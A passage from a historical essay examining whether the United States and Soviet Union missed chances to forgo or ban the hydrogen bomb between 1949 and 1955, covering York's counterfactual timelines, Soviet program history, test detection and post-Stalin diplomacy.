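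The public may have been more open to an offer than Truman assumed. A poll around the time of his announcement found 73 percent in favor of building the bomb and 18 percent against. But the same people split almost evenly on whether the government should first try to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union. In a poll that March, 68 percent wanted to try for international control before going ahead, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. These figures support Bundy's complaint that Acheson had treated public opinion as fixed.

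### What the United States would have risked by waiting

Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time. He argued that if the United States had waited for a successful Soviet test, it might never have had the chance to catch up. York tested this belief against the dates when the two countries exploded their bombs.

The first American hydrogen bomb test, Mike, took place on November 1, 1952 and yielded 10 megatons. The first Soviet explosion to use fusion came less than a year later, on August 12, 1953, which is why people often describe the race as close. York argues that the Soviet device was a different kind of weapon from Mike. It used a large amount of fissionable material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel and yielded a few hundred kilotons, probably less than the American fission bomb of November 1952. The Soviet Union first tested a true superbomb, in which a small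 fission explosion ignites a much larger fusion one, in November 1955, three years after Mike.

York then imagined that Truman had followed the advisers and given up the bomb, but that the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. He assumed the Americans would have started a crash program as soon as they detected the Soviet test of August 1953, since the debris would have shown that it was partly thermonuclear. The actual American program took a little under three years from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At that pace, a program started in August 1953 would have produced an American superbomb by about April 1956. York thought the Americans might have done it up to seven months faster, because they would have had better computers, three more years of theory, and the results of the booster tests.

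| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In York's worst case, the Soviets would have tested a superbomb at most about five months before the Americans. He did not think this would have mattered, because building a stockpile takes much longer and the United States had more production capacity. In the meantime, the United States would have had its atomic bombs, including 500-kiloton ones. In his most probable case, the Americans would have stayed ahead. He assumed that the Mike test had encouraged the Soviet designers and that its fallout might have given them useful clues, so they would have taken some years longer without it. This depends on what those designers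 knew and when, and York was writing long before anyone could ask them.

The worst case doesn't depend on that assumption, which makes it the stronger part of his argument. It does assume that American intelligence would have recognized the August 1953 test for what it was, and that Washington would have reacted at once. Both seem likely, given how Washington reacted to the first Soviet atomic bomb.

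York argued that the risk of American restraint was small and the possible benefit very large. In the best outcome he could see, neither country would have found the design until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and the two leaders might then have reached an agreement. He gave this much less than an even chance.

Bundy found the technical argument convincing and called Strauss's fear "almost surely nonsense". But he thought York had overlooked the politics. If a president had decided on his own to stay out of the race and the Soviets had then appeared to break through, the political damage to him would have been very heavy, whatever the experts said about stockpiles. Explaining in August 1953 that the Soviet bomb was not a true superbomb would have done him little good.

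This is a strong objection to the majority's proposal but a weaker one to the proposal Bundy preferred. A president who had publicly offered a ban, kept his theorists at work, and resumed testing as soon as the Soviets broke their word could have defended himself much more easily. If Stalin had refused the offer outright, Truman could have gone ahead within months. York's dates therefore support Fermi and Rabi's proposal more than Oppenheimer and Conant's. They suggest that the United States could have proposed a ban at acceptable risk, even if Stalin had used the delay to get ahead.

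### The last attempt, 1952

Most of the remaining opposition among the physicists faded in 1950. War broke out in Korea in June, and Chinese troops entered it that autumn. Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to advise on the bomb, though Bethe still hoped it would prove impossible. That seemed possible, because new calculations showed that Teller's original design would be extremely difficult to ignite. In 1951 Teller and Ulam found a workable design, and the laboratory began to prepare a full test.

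In April 1952 the State Department set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. The other members were Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey, the president of Dartmouth College, and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) show that all five attended a session on May 6 with officials including Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor in policy planning. Bundy, the panel's secretary, sent Dulles the minutes of the June meeting with his *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952).

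The panel urged the government not to carry out the first test. Bush was already convinced that the test would end the last chance to keep hydrogen bombs out of the world, and he took his case privately to Acheson. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, Bush explained that he had wanted a simple agreement to make no more tests, which was a more practical form of the Fermi-Rabi pledge. He thought the agreement would police itself, because each side would know at once if the other broke it.

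Bush was right about the timing. Before the test, a ban would have treated both countries alike, since neither had a hydrogen bomb. Afterwards, it would have left the United States with a proven design and the Soviet Union without one, and Stalin would have been very unlikely to sign it.

But the two sides were already unequal before the test. In 1949 nobody knew how to build the weapon. By the summer of 1952 the Americans had a design they expected to work and a device nearly ready to explode. If talks had broken down, they could have tested it within weeks, while a Soviet government that had really stopped work would have lost the time spent talking. Stalin might have suspected the same trick he saw in the Baruch Plan. Unlike the plan, though, a test ban would not have required him to reveal his mines and plants first, so he would have lost much less by trying it.

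A short delay of the test would have done little military harm to the United States. The device weighed about 80 tons, too much to be a usable weapon, and officials expected to need another 18 months after a successful test to put hydrogen bombs in the stockpile. Postponing the test for a few months would have delayed those bombs by about as long.

Acheson still refused. In Bundy's account, he would not try to change a plan with so much technical success and political support. Bundy thought Acheson was almost surely right that nobody could stop it by then. The country was at war and about to elect a new president. Truman never had to consider the argument, because nobody asked him to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. Some people suggested waiting until after the election for unrelated reasons, and he took this as a proposal to let politics affect national security. Mike exploded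 three days before the vote, with about twice the expected yield.

Bernstein's separate article on the 1952 episode, *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), asks in its subtitle whether it was "A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?" The episode is a weaker example of an unexplored alternative than 1949, because a State Department panel considered holding back the test and the secretary of state heard the argument and rejected it, whereas in 1949 nobody in a position to act examined the idea. The evidence that a deal was available is equally poor for both years, since neither attempt got as far as asking Moscow.

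Bundy's 1982 essay credits Bush with understanding what was at stake in 1952. It does not mention the panel or Bundy's own work for it, although he had taken minutes for a group that tried to stop the test for much the same reasons. That work gave him good grounds for thinking that people could have worked out a test ban at the time, because he had sat in meetings with some who came close to doing so. But it also made him a less detached witness. When he wrote thirty years later that the government should have explored the idea, he was also defending advice he had helped to prepare.

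The panel delivered its final report in January 1953, as Truman and Acheson were leaving office. It recommended that the government be more candid with the public about nuclear weapons. According to the review of *Danger and Survival*, Eisenhower's subordinates buried that recommendation.

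## The Soviet hydrogen bomb program and the chance that Moscow would have held back

Nobody asked Stalin in 1949 or 1952 whether he would forgo the hydrogen bomb, so historians have to infer his likely answer, partly from how far his own program had got when Truman announced his decision on January 31, 1950. If Soviet engineers were already building the bomb, Stalin could have matched American restraint only by stopping a project under way. If they were not, Truman's announcement may have prompted them to start.

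### Before and after Truman's announcement

Soviet physicists began theoretical work on a hydrogen bomb in 1945, after spies reported that Teller was working on a superbomb at Los Alamos. In 1946 a few of the physicists wrote a brief report saying that such a weapon was probably possible, but the atomic bomb had to come first.

Fuchs revived the subject in 1948, when he passed on an account of a conference Teller held at Los Alamos in April 1946. The country's leaders received the material, and in June the government ordered two groups to study the design of a hydrogen bomb. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that one group, under Zeldovich, received Fuchs's material, while the other, under the physicist Igor Tamm, did not. Tamm's group included his former student Sakharov, who had more than once refused to work on the atomic bomb.

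Sakharov's group, which did not have the stolen material, did better. Fuchs had described a design that Teller favored at the time, in which an atomic bomb would start a fusion reaction that spread through a tube of fuel. Zeldovich's group studied a version of it, but neither country could make it work. Sakharov instead proposed layers of uranium and fusion fuel, a design he named *Sloika* after a layered pastry. By 1949 the Soviets had also thought of using lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen, as the fuel.

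That summer the leading physicists met at the weapons laboratory and recommended that Beria go ahead. He was preoccupied with the first atomic test and did nothing, even for five months after it succeeded. He may have been more concerned with making atomic bombs, since the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second one only on November 1 and for a third on December 28, according to Holloway.

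Beria acted as soon as he learned of Truman's announcement. He asked Kurchatov and others to draft two decrees, one on building the bomb and one on producing its materials, including the form of lithium it needed. Stalin received the drafts around February 24 and signed them at once. In a covering letter, Beria told him that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans were going to have it.

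Historians can now compare the Soviet steps with the American ones. *American and Soviet H-bomb development programmes* (Goncharov, 1996) does this for the physical ideas behind the two bombs.

| Date | Soviet step | American development shortly before it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | Two groups begin design studies | None, but Fuchs had just reported on Teller's 1946 conference |
| Summer 1949 | Physicists recommend going ahead; Beria does not act | None |
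| February 1950 | Stalin signs orders to build the bomb | Truman's announcement, January 31 |
| December 1952 | Beria demands faster work on the layered device | Mike test, November 1 (10 megatons) |
| August 12, 1953 | First test of the layered device (400 kilotons) | None |
| January 1954 | Zeldovich and Sakharov sketch a two-stage bomb | None |
| November 22, 1955 | First test of a two-stage bomb (1.6 megatons) | Pacific tests of spring 1954 (up to 15 megatons) |

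Soviet research began well before Truman's announcement, but the order to build the bomb came after it. In January 1950 the two countries were in similar positions, each with a small research effort, although Soviet scientists had recommended building the bomb and American advisers had opposed it. The layered device needed highly enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union did not have until 1951. To forgo the hydrogen bomb at the time of Truman's decision, Stalin would have had to give up a line of research and a promising design, but no factories and no weapon.

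Holloway sees a strong element of imitation in the hydrogen bomb race, especially on the Soviet side, because the Americans were ahead. He sums up the attitude as "They have this, we must have this." Truman's announcement seems to have turned the Soviet hydrogen bomb from a laboratory project into an urgent one, as Hiroshima had done for the atomic bomb. But Beria already had the physicists' recommendation, and he would probably have returned to it anyway once he had a few atomic bombs.

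The years 1947 to 1949 also give reason to doubt that Moscow would have held back. The Americans did almost no work on the hydrogen bomb in that period, yet in the middle of it the Soviets set up their two groups, in response to news of a conference held two years earlier. This suggests that American inactivity would have had no effect on Stalin unless he knew about it and believed it. It was hardly a test of how he would have responded to declared restraint, since the Americans had not announced any and Moscow did not know how little they were doing.

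### What counted as a hydrogen bomb

In the layered device, conventional explosives compress a core of enriched uranium surrounded by alternating layers of fusion fuel and ordinary uranium. The core explodes and ignites the fusion fuel, which releases very fast neutrons that split the surrounding uranium. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the design has a limited yield because chemical explosives cannot compress a large mass hard enough. By mid-1954, Soviet designers had found that a bomb of practical size could not easily exceed half a megaton to one megaton without a large amount of costly tritium.

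A two-stage bomb avoids this limit. It has an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy case and a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other. Radiation from the atomic bomb compresses the capsule far more than chemical explosives could, and a larger capsule gives a bigger explosion. Mike and the Soviet bomb of November 1955 both worked this way.

American experts have usually said, as York did, that the device of August 1953 was not a true hydrogen bomb. Bethe, who had helped analyze its debris, called it "a big boosted fission weapon", but Carson Mark, who led theoretical work at Los Alamos, had no objection to calling it a hydrogen bomb. Soviet leaders had no doubt that it was one. Four days before the test, Premier Georgy Malenkov announced that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, and afterwards *Pravda* reported the explosion of "one of a variety of hydrogen bombs".

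The argument sounds like one about prestige, but negotiators of a test ban would have faced it too. The proportion of energy from fusion could not have settled it. About 20 percent of the energy of the Soviet device came from fusion and 80 percent from fission, and Wellerstein and Geist give the same ratio for Mike, which was 25 times as powerful. The negotiators could have tried several definitions:

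- They could have banned any explosion that involved fusion, which would have caught the device of 1953.
- They could have set a limit of one megaton. The device of 1953 would have been legal, though not the 1.8-megaton version that Soviet designers planned later. The Soviets tested their two-stage bomb at half its predicted power, and with a further reduction they might have slipped it under the limit as well.
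- They could have set a lower limit, such as 300 kilotons. That would have caught the layered device, but it would also have ended work on the 500-kiloton fission bomb that the Americans tested in November 1952.

A ban on two-stage bombs in particular was impossible in 1950, because nobody had thought of the design.

Wellerstein and Geist suggest that the layered device led Soviet designers to the two-stage bomb. The earliest Soviet document on the idea, a January 1954 memo by Zeldovich and Sakharov, includes a sketch of a box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a *Sloika* at the other. The designers had struggled to compress the layers with explosives and apparently realized that they could use an atomic bomb instead. If a ban had allowed the layered device, Soviet scientists could have tested it and come close to the superbomb without breaking the agreement.

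A ban on all fusion was therefore the strongest version, but the Americans would have had to give up the booster to get it. They would also have been asking Stalin for more than they realized, because in 1950 they did not know that his physicists had a workable design or that their own favorite design would fail. The Soviet government had good reason to prefer a high yield limit and present it as a reasonable compromise.

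### Who could have detected a violation

Fermi and Rabi had relied on detecting tests from a distance, and the Americans were good at this. By September 1953 a panel that included Bethe and Fermi had studied debris from the Soviet test and concluded that the test involved "a substantial thermonuclear reaction". The panel could also estimate how much of the energy came from fusion.

Even for the Americans, detecting an explosion was easier than showing that it involved fusion. In August 1952, less than three months before the Mike test, the US Air Force's *Detection and Identification of IVY (Mike)* considered whether anyone could positively identify the explosion as thermonuclear from debris collected far away.

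Very fast neutrons from fusion turn some of a bomb's ordinary uranium into uranium-237, which gave Soviet scientists one way to tell whether a bomb had used fusion. In *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955) compared the amount of uranium-237 with the amount of barium-140, a common product of fission. The ratio was 4.6 for the layered device of August 1953 and 0.16 for an ordinary atomic bomb that the Soviets exploded in September 1954. Anyone with an equally good sample could have distinguished the layered device from a fission bomb.

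But the ratio did not indicate a bomb's yield. Bravo, the largest American test of 1954, yielded 15 megatons but gave a ratio of 0.9, far below that of the much weaker Soviet device. Monitors enforcing a yield limit would have needed other measurements.

The Soviet Union was much worse than the United States at learning about the other's bombs from test debris. Its scientists analyzed fragments from Mike that were collected from the air over Soviet territory in March 1953, months after the explosion, and had only about a hundredth of the radioactivity needed for a thorough analysis. Uranium-237 has a half-life of about a week, so practically none was left by then. Holloway says Soviet officials were not even sure that Mike had been thermonuclear. A memo to Malenkov after Stalin's death reported that the Americans had probably conducted a thermonuclear test, or one with some thermonuclear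 element, but gave no yield.

Soviet scientists first collected debris from nuclear explosions systematically in the spring of 1954, using filters mounted on aircraft. They expected the cloud from Bravo to reach Soviet territory around March 10, but flights up to March 20 found no increase in radioactivity. They got better samples from flights between Beijing and Canton, which picked up debris from two explosions that the scientists could not have studied from Soviet airspace alone. The aircraft flew about 390,000 kilometers in all.

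Bush was therefore too optimistic in believing that a ban would police itself, at least for the Soviet Union in 1952. To detect an American test, Stalin would have had to rely partly on spies and American newspapers, or on the difficulty of keeping a ten-megaton explosion in the Pacific secret when thousands of people took part in it. These problems did not rule out a ban, since a Soviet government with a treaty to monitor could have started its flights earlier, and the two sides could have agreed to collect samples in other countries. But the proposal favored the United States more than its supporters supposed, and Stalin could reasonably have objected to it if he suspected American tricks.

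### Did American debris give away the design?

Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, extended York's suggestion that Mike's fallout had helped the Soviet designers. According to a news report, *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted*, they argued that the proportions of isotopes in the debris were a clue that the fusion fuel had been enormously compressed, which was the secret of the design. They said the British had learned this from the fallout of a Soviet bomb, and speculated that the Soviets had learned it from Mike's.

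Veterans of Los Alamos disagreed about whether fallout from the Mike test could have tipped off the Soviets. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reports that when Hirsch and Mathews asked Bethe, he immediately said yes. Mark doubted that anyone could work out Mike's construction from its debris. Teller thought Sakharov was clever enough to have invented the bomb without help. Soviet physicists read the article in translation in 1991, in a journal issue honoring Sakharov. *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996) later discussed it in the same journal.

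The Soviet documents are hard to reconcile with Hirsch and Mathews's theory. Kurchatov's laboratory had only a tiny and very late sample from Mike, and it did not recognize the American design even when it had better samples. In February 1955 its scientists examined debris from three American tests of 1954 and concluded that all three devices resembled the Soviet layered device. In November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials asked the party leadership for permission to test the two-stage bomb. They wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought it likely because of the size of the American explosions.

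Fuchs does not seem to have been the source either, although he had worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on a design that used radiation to compress fuel, and had described it to the Soviets. Wellerstein and Geist conclude that the spies' thermonuclear information was of limited value. They add that the Russian security services would have had a strong motive to claim credit, since doing so would have discredited Sakharov, who became a prominent dissident. Chadwick (2026) also says in *The spark of the Super* that the Soviets made their progress independently.

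American tests could still have helped in a simpler way, by showing that very large explosions were possible. Holloway thinks the tests of spring 1954 triggered the Soviet discovery. They cannot have produced the first idea, because the January 1954 memo predates them, but they may have made the designers take the idea more seriously. By the time Soviet scientists planned their flights, one of them was using a yield of 17 megatons in his calculations.

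Mike, by contrast, made the Soviets work faster on the design they already had. On December 2, 1952, Beria wrote that the Americans appeared to have tested devices of the same type as the *Sloika*, and he demanded every effort to finish the Soviet one. York was therefore probably wrong to think that the Soviets learned from Mike that there was a better design. But he may have been right that American restraint would have slowed them, though for a different reason. If Truman had never made his announcement, Beria might have left the physicists' recommendation unanswered for longer, and the *Sloika* would have come later too.

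### Whether Stalin would have joined a ban

Sakharov gave the best-known answer in his memoirs. He thought that Stalin and Beria already understood what the hydrogen bomb could do and that nothing would have persuaded them to stop. He believed they would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

Sakharov is a very strong witness for people who think Truman had no choice. He worked on the bomb from 1948, knew Beria, and later campaigned against nuclear testing, so he had no obvious motive to defend the American program. But he was a young physicist then and had no part in Stalin's decisions. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, he wrote his memoirs between 1980 and 1986, while in exile inside the Soviet Union. His own reasons for building the bomb may also have influenced his judgment. Holloway says that Sakharov never renounced this work,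 because he had believed that the Soviet Union needed a deterrent and that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

Nobody inside the Soviet project seems to have argued against building the hydrogen bomb. Holloway finds no sign among its scientists of the moral objections that the American advisers raised in 1949. After Hiroshima they held the Americans responsible, because they had built and used the bomb first. Sakharov recalled that he began to think about his own responsibility when he saw birds with burned-out eyes at the test site in November 1955. If Stalin had received an American offer in 1950, he would have had no scientific adviser like Fermi or Rabi to recommend it.

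Sakharov's judgment is most damaging to the position of the majority of the American advisers, who wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever anyone else did. Stalin could have taken advantage of that and built his own. Under a mutual ban with a public threat to resume work, the Americans would go ahead with a much larger industry than his if he refused, but he would face no American hydrogen bomb for as long as he signed and kept the agreement. He might have found signing worthwhile even if he believed the offer was a trick.

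A pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb would also have been easier to accept than Stimson's halt or the Baruch Plan, because in 1950 neither country had the weapon. Without a system of international control, the pledge would have looked much like the treaty Gromyko had proposed in 1946. The Soviet government had demanded a ban on atomic weapons for years, so it would have found it awkward to refuse a ban on the most destructive of them, though it might have replied that the ban should cover every atomic weapon.

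Stalin still had strong reasons to refuse. He had a handful of atomic bombs against more than two hundred American ones, and a ban would have preserved that gap. A country with few bombs gains more from making each one more powerful, and the layered device turned out to be 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb in a casing of roughly the same size. He could also have signed, let his designers prepare, and broken the agreement when they were ready. That would fit Sakharov's view of him, since he would have been exploiting the Americans' mistake. It is much easier to imagine Stalin signing a ban than keeping it, and a deal was available only if he would have done both.

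If there was a good time to ask Stalin to hold back, it was probably between the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 and Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement five months later. Fermi and Rabi wrote their proposal in the middle of that period, when Beria had his own physicists' recommendation but had not acted on it. By 1952, when Bush went to Acheson, Soviet scientists had been working for two years under decrees Stalin had signed.

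## Stalin's death and the chance of nuclear limits, 1953 to 1955

Stalin died on March 5, 1953, six weeks after Eisenhower became president. Some of the best arguments that Moscow would have refused any limit apply only while he was alive. Sakharov, for example, said that nothing would have persuaded Stalin and Beria to give up the hydrogen bomb, but both men were dead by the end of 1953. If the Soviet government was ever going to accept nuclear limits between 1944 and 1955, it was most likely to do so in the two and a half years after Stalin's death.

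### The new leaders

Nobody inherited all of Stalin's power. While he was ill, official announcements gave responsibility to the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, as a CIA study of the succession noted. Malenkov became premier, Molotov returned to the foreign ministry, and Nikita Khrushchev took charge of the party. Beria still ran the atomic project and regained control of the police, but his colleagues arrested him on June 26.

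Stalin's successors moved quickly on Korea, where an armistice ended the war on July 27. Eisenhower later claimed that his threats to use the bomb had made the armistice possible, but Holloway concludes from Russian documents that Stalin's death was the key event. In his hydrogen bomb speech of August 8, Malenkov attacked American policy but denied that another world war was inevitable. The British ambassador, A. Gascoigne, told London that this gave him "a certain modicum of satisfaction" (*Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union, A. Gascoigne*, 1953).

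The Soviet weapons program did not slow down after Stalin's death. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb* counts three Soviet nuclear tests before he died and sixteen between August 1953 and the end of 1955. In November 1953 Vyacheslav Malyshev, who had taken over the atomic industry, and several colleagues wrote to Malenkov and Khrushchev about putting a nuclear warhead on a long-range missile (Malyshev 1953, *Memorandum by V. A. Malyshev, et. al., to the Presidium*). At a party meeting in July 1953, Beria's accusers complained that he had decided to test the hydrogen bomb without telling them. But Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok point out in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project that the test was still more than a month away, and that the accusers authorized it themselves.

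### Malenkov and the end of civilization

On March 12, 1954, Malenkov said in an election speech that a new world war fought with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". Party doctrine held that such a war would destroy capitalism and leave socialism standing. TIME's *The Cold War* said Malenkov's statement was news to the Russians. Anastas Mikoyan, another senior leader, kept to the usual line that day and said that Soviet bombs were meant to deter aggressors.

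Kurchatov and three other leading scientists from the atomic project made a similar argument that month in a draft article called "The Danger of Atomic War and President Eisenhower's Proposal". They warned that designers could make hydrogen bombs almost as powerful as they liked, that one bomb could flatten every house within 10 to 15 kilometers, and that there was practically no defense. They also warned that wind would carry radioactive material far beyond the countries at war. They believed that about a hundred hydrogen bombs would make life impossible everywhere on earth. That number was almost certainly far too low, but they were right about the general danger. They called for a complete ban on military uses of atomic energy.

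Malyshev, who had helped write the article, sent it to Khrushchev on April 1, with copies to Malenkov and Molotov. He suggested publishing it under the names of scientists who were well known abroad and had nothing to do with weapons. It never appeared, presumably because Khrushchev or Molotov objected.

Smirnov and Zubok think Malenkov had probably heard the scientists' argument before his speech. He may have, but he could also have reached his conclusion from the news. The scientists finished their draft only at the end of March, after he spoke. The American Bravo test on March 1 had already spread fallout over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, and reports that the Americans had evacuated people from nearby islands appeared the day before his speech.

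Malenkov offered the United States nothing in the speech. A leader who believes that nuclear war would end civilization may want to limit the weapons, but he may also want to build enough to deter an attack. The scientists did ask for a ban, but it was the total ban that Soviet diplomats had demanded since 1946, and Smirnov and Zubok mention no suggestion for verifying it.

Malenkov's colleagues soon made him back down. After they criticized him at a Central Committee meeting in April, he declared that the Soviet Union would answer an atomic attack with the same weapons and that capitalism would collapse as a result. On January 31, 1955, the committee met to remove him as premier. The Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955) records Khrushchev complaining that foreign communists had taken Malenkov's speech for the party line. Molotov said that even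 the Italian communist leader Palmiro Togliatti was now repeating this "gibberish". He asked why people should build socialism if they believed that everyone would die in a war, and said it would be better to supply them all with coffins.

But Malenkov's statement that nuclear war would be a catastrophe was only one reason for his fall. The decree removing him, which Khrushchev read out at a party meeting (Wilson Center, *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group of the USSR*, 1955), has one short passage on the speech and much more on his failures in agriculture and administration and his long alliance with Beria. Khrushchev was soon talking about nuclear war in much the same way as Malenkov had. Smirnov and Zubok are unsure whether he had ever believed the charge against the speech or had only found it useful.

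### What Eisenhower offered

Eisenhower first responded to the change of leadership in Moscow on April 16, 1953, in his speech "The Chance for Peace". He asked the new leaders to prove their good faith with deeds, including an armistice in Korea, a treaty for Austria, a free and united Germany, and free choice for the countries of Eastern Europe. He said governments could then turn to disarmament, including international control of atomic energy, a ban on atomic weapons, and inspection under the United Nations.

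Eisenhower's disarmament proposal, which included a ban on atomic weapons, would in principle have limited weapons more than any other he made in his first term. But he gave no numbers or dates and put disarmament last. The Soviet Union would have had to give up much of what it had gained in the war, then accept the kind of inspection it had refused in 1946. In return, it could have cut military spending, as its new leaders wanted, and would no longer have faced the threat of American bombs if the ban took effect.

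Operation Candor, by contrast, was a plan to talk to Americans about the nuclear danger, and it would not have limited any weapons or asked anything of Moscow. The disarmament panel of 1952 had recommended telling the public more about this danger, and NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) treats the panel's report as part of the background to Atoms for Peace. Eisenhower's staff spent much of 1953 drafting a speech, but the drafts dwelt on what an attack would do to American cities, and he wanted to give people some hope as well. So the project turned into a proposal to other governments, which he presented to the United Nations on December 8. In that speech, *Atoms for Peace*, he explained that he had first meant to say these things mainly to the American people.

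Under Atoms for Peace, governments would give an international agency uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles for peaceful use. Eisenhower also offered to meet privately with the other powers to look for a solution to the arms race, according to an American government chronology that the human rights group ICAAD has posted online.

The plan could have limited weapons a little, because neither country could make bombs from material it had given away. But Eisenhower set no quantities, and both sides could have continued to produce as much as they wanted. Equal contributions would also have weakened the Soviet Union more, since it had much less material. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position. In return, Moscow would have gained contact with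 Western nuclear science and a say in the new agency.

According to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet propagandists rejected the idea at once, and the government replied later in December after more thought. It was willing to talk, but it also wanted to discuss an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower could hardly have agreed to such a promise. Less than six weeks before his speech, he had adopted a defense policy, described by Holloway, under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". He wanted to save money on conventional forces by relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation.

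Kurchatov and his colleagues also objected that a reactor built for electricity makes plutonium. They calculated that one power station could produce enough for dozens of bombs a year, so spreading the technology would increase the supply of weapons. The Soviet government eventually joined talks on the agency. An American paper also posted by ICAAD praises the success of a 1955 scientific conference at Geneva, but says the Soviets never took up the part of the proposal meant to slow the arms race.

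Eisenhower presented his Open Skies proposal at the Geneva summit on July 21, 1955. Under the proposal, the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. Neither would have to give up any weapons. Eisenhower argued that the flights would make a surprise attack harder to prepare and could later lead to limits on weapons.

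The Soviet Union would have given up much of its secrecy and learned fairly little, since foreigners could already learn so much about the United States from maps and newspapers. Photographs would have shown American bombers where to find Soviet airfields. They would also have shown that the country was weaker than its government claimed. That year the US Air Force wrongly predicted that the Soviets would soon have far more bombers than the United States. The proposal involved the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but it included no limit on arms to make the loss of secrecy worthwhile. Khrushchev told Eisenhower the same day that it was a scheme for spying. A year later the United States began taking such photographs without permission, from U-2 spy planes.

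### The Soviet proposal of May 1955 and the ban on tests

The Soviet Union made the most detailed offer of these years on May 10, 1955. In September 1954, according to the ICAAD chronology, it had accepted a British and French plan as a basis for talks, and so no longer insisted on banning the bomb before anything else. *The Decade Under Khrushchev 1954-1964* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) labels the next eight months "Oscillation". The May offer included ceilings on the great powers' armed forces close to the figures the West had suggested, an early end to nuclear tests, foreign observers at ports, railway junctions and airfields, and, near the end of the process, a ban on nuclear weapons. It also called for closing foreign bases, which American bombers depended on. The pamphlet containing the text, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), promised "the end of the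 cold war" on its cover. According to the Catholic magazine Commonweal (1955), the Soviets had made considerable progress, but not enough to justify abandoning NATO's defenses. American delegates at first welcomed parts of the proposal, but the talks broke off before the Geneva summit, and in September the United States put all its earlier positions on hold.

A test ban would have been the easiest limit to check, at least for large explosions, since both countries were now collecting debris from the air. In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests. Eisenhower said in February 1955 that the United States had nothing to gain from a separate ban on thermonuclear tests. In June, after a second review by officials, he approved their conclusion that a moratorium would be against American interests unless it was part of a comprehensive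 disarmament agreement, according to the ICAAD chronology.

Washington examined the idea of a test ban twice, so a ban in 1955 was not an unexplored alternative like the Fermi-Rabi pledge. But it remains unclear whether Moscow would have accepted one on its own. The Soviet Union did not test its first two-stage bomb until November 1955, so a ban that summer would have left it with only the layered device. Either its leaders were willing to stay behind to stop the race, or they expected the Americans to refuse. Washington could have learned something about their intentions by offering to discuss tests separately.

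### A German settlement would not have been a nuclear one

Many claims about a missed chance after Stalin are really about Germany, where there is more evidence that Soviet policy might have changed. In spring 1953 Beria wanted to stop building socialism in East Germany, and Malenkov supported him. According to the decree against Malenkov, they were prepared to withdraw from the country and accept a united, neutral, capitalist Germany. Most of their colleagues opposed them. Khrushchev later argued that if the Soviets gave up East Germany, the West would next tell them to leave Poland and Czechoslovakia.

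This account comes from men who were explaining why they had removed two rivals, so they had reason to make the proposal sound like surrender. At the meeting in January 1955, Malenkov said he had meant only that the Soviets should not set socialism as a goal for East Germany while campaigning for reunification. When his accusers pressed him, he admitted his position had been wrong. The United States might also not have accepted a neutral Germany, since it wanted West German soldiers in the Western alliance.

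An agreement on Germany would not by itself have reduced the number of bombs on either side. Beria, the strongest supporter of changing Soviet policy on Germany, was preparing the Soviet hydrogen bomb test at the same time. A settlement might have made later arms talks easier by moving the two armies apart and reducing the need for American nuclear weapons in Europe, but this argument depends on many more guesses.

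Austria provides a partial test of that idea. Eisenhower had asked the Soviet Union to sign an Austrian treaty as proof of good faith. It did so in May 1955, agreeing to withdraw its troops in return for Austrian neutrality. The treaty lasted, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on building and testing nuclear weapons.

### Who or what stood in the way?

In work on the Austrian treaty and later in *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), the political scientist Deborah Larson argues that the two governments sometimes had interests in common but failed to reach agreements because neither trusted the other. She thinks a government can overcome this mistrust by making concessions on its own and inviting the other side to respond, as the Soviets did over Austria.

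Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, doubts that mistrust was the main problem. He contrasts two situations from game theory. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, both sides would rather limit their weapons than race, but each is tempted to cheat and fears that the other will, so reassurance can help. In Deadlock, at least one side would rather keep arming, so reassurance makes no difference. Evangelista agrees that the two sides were close on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955, but he concludes from American documents that the United States did not want one. Officials refused to release much of one of these documents, a memorandum by the secretary of defense, in 1982, and it became available in full only in 1989.

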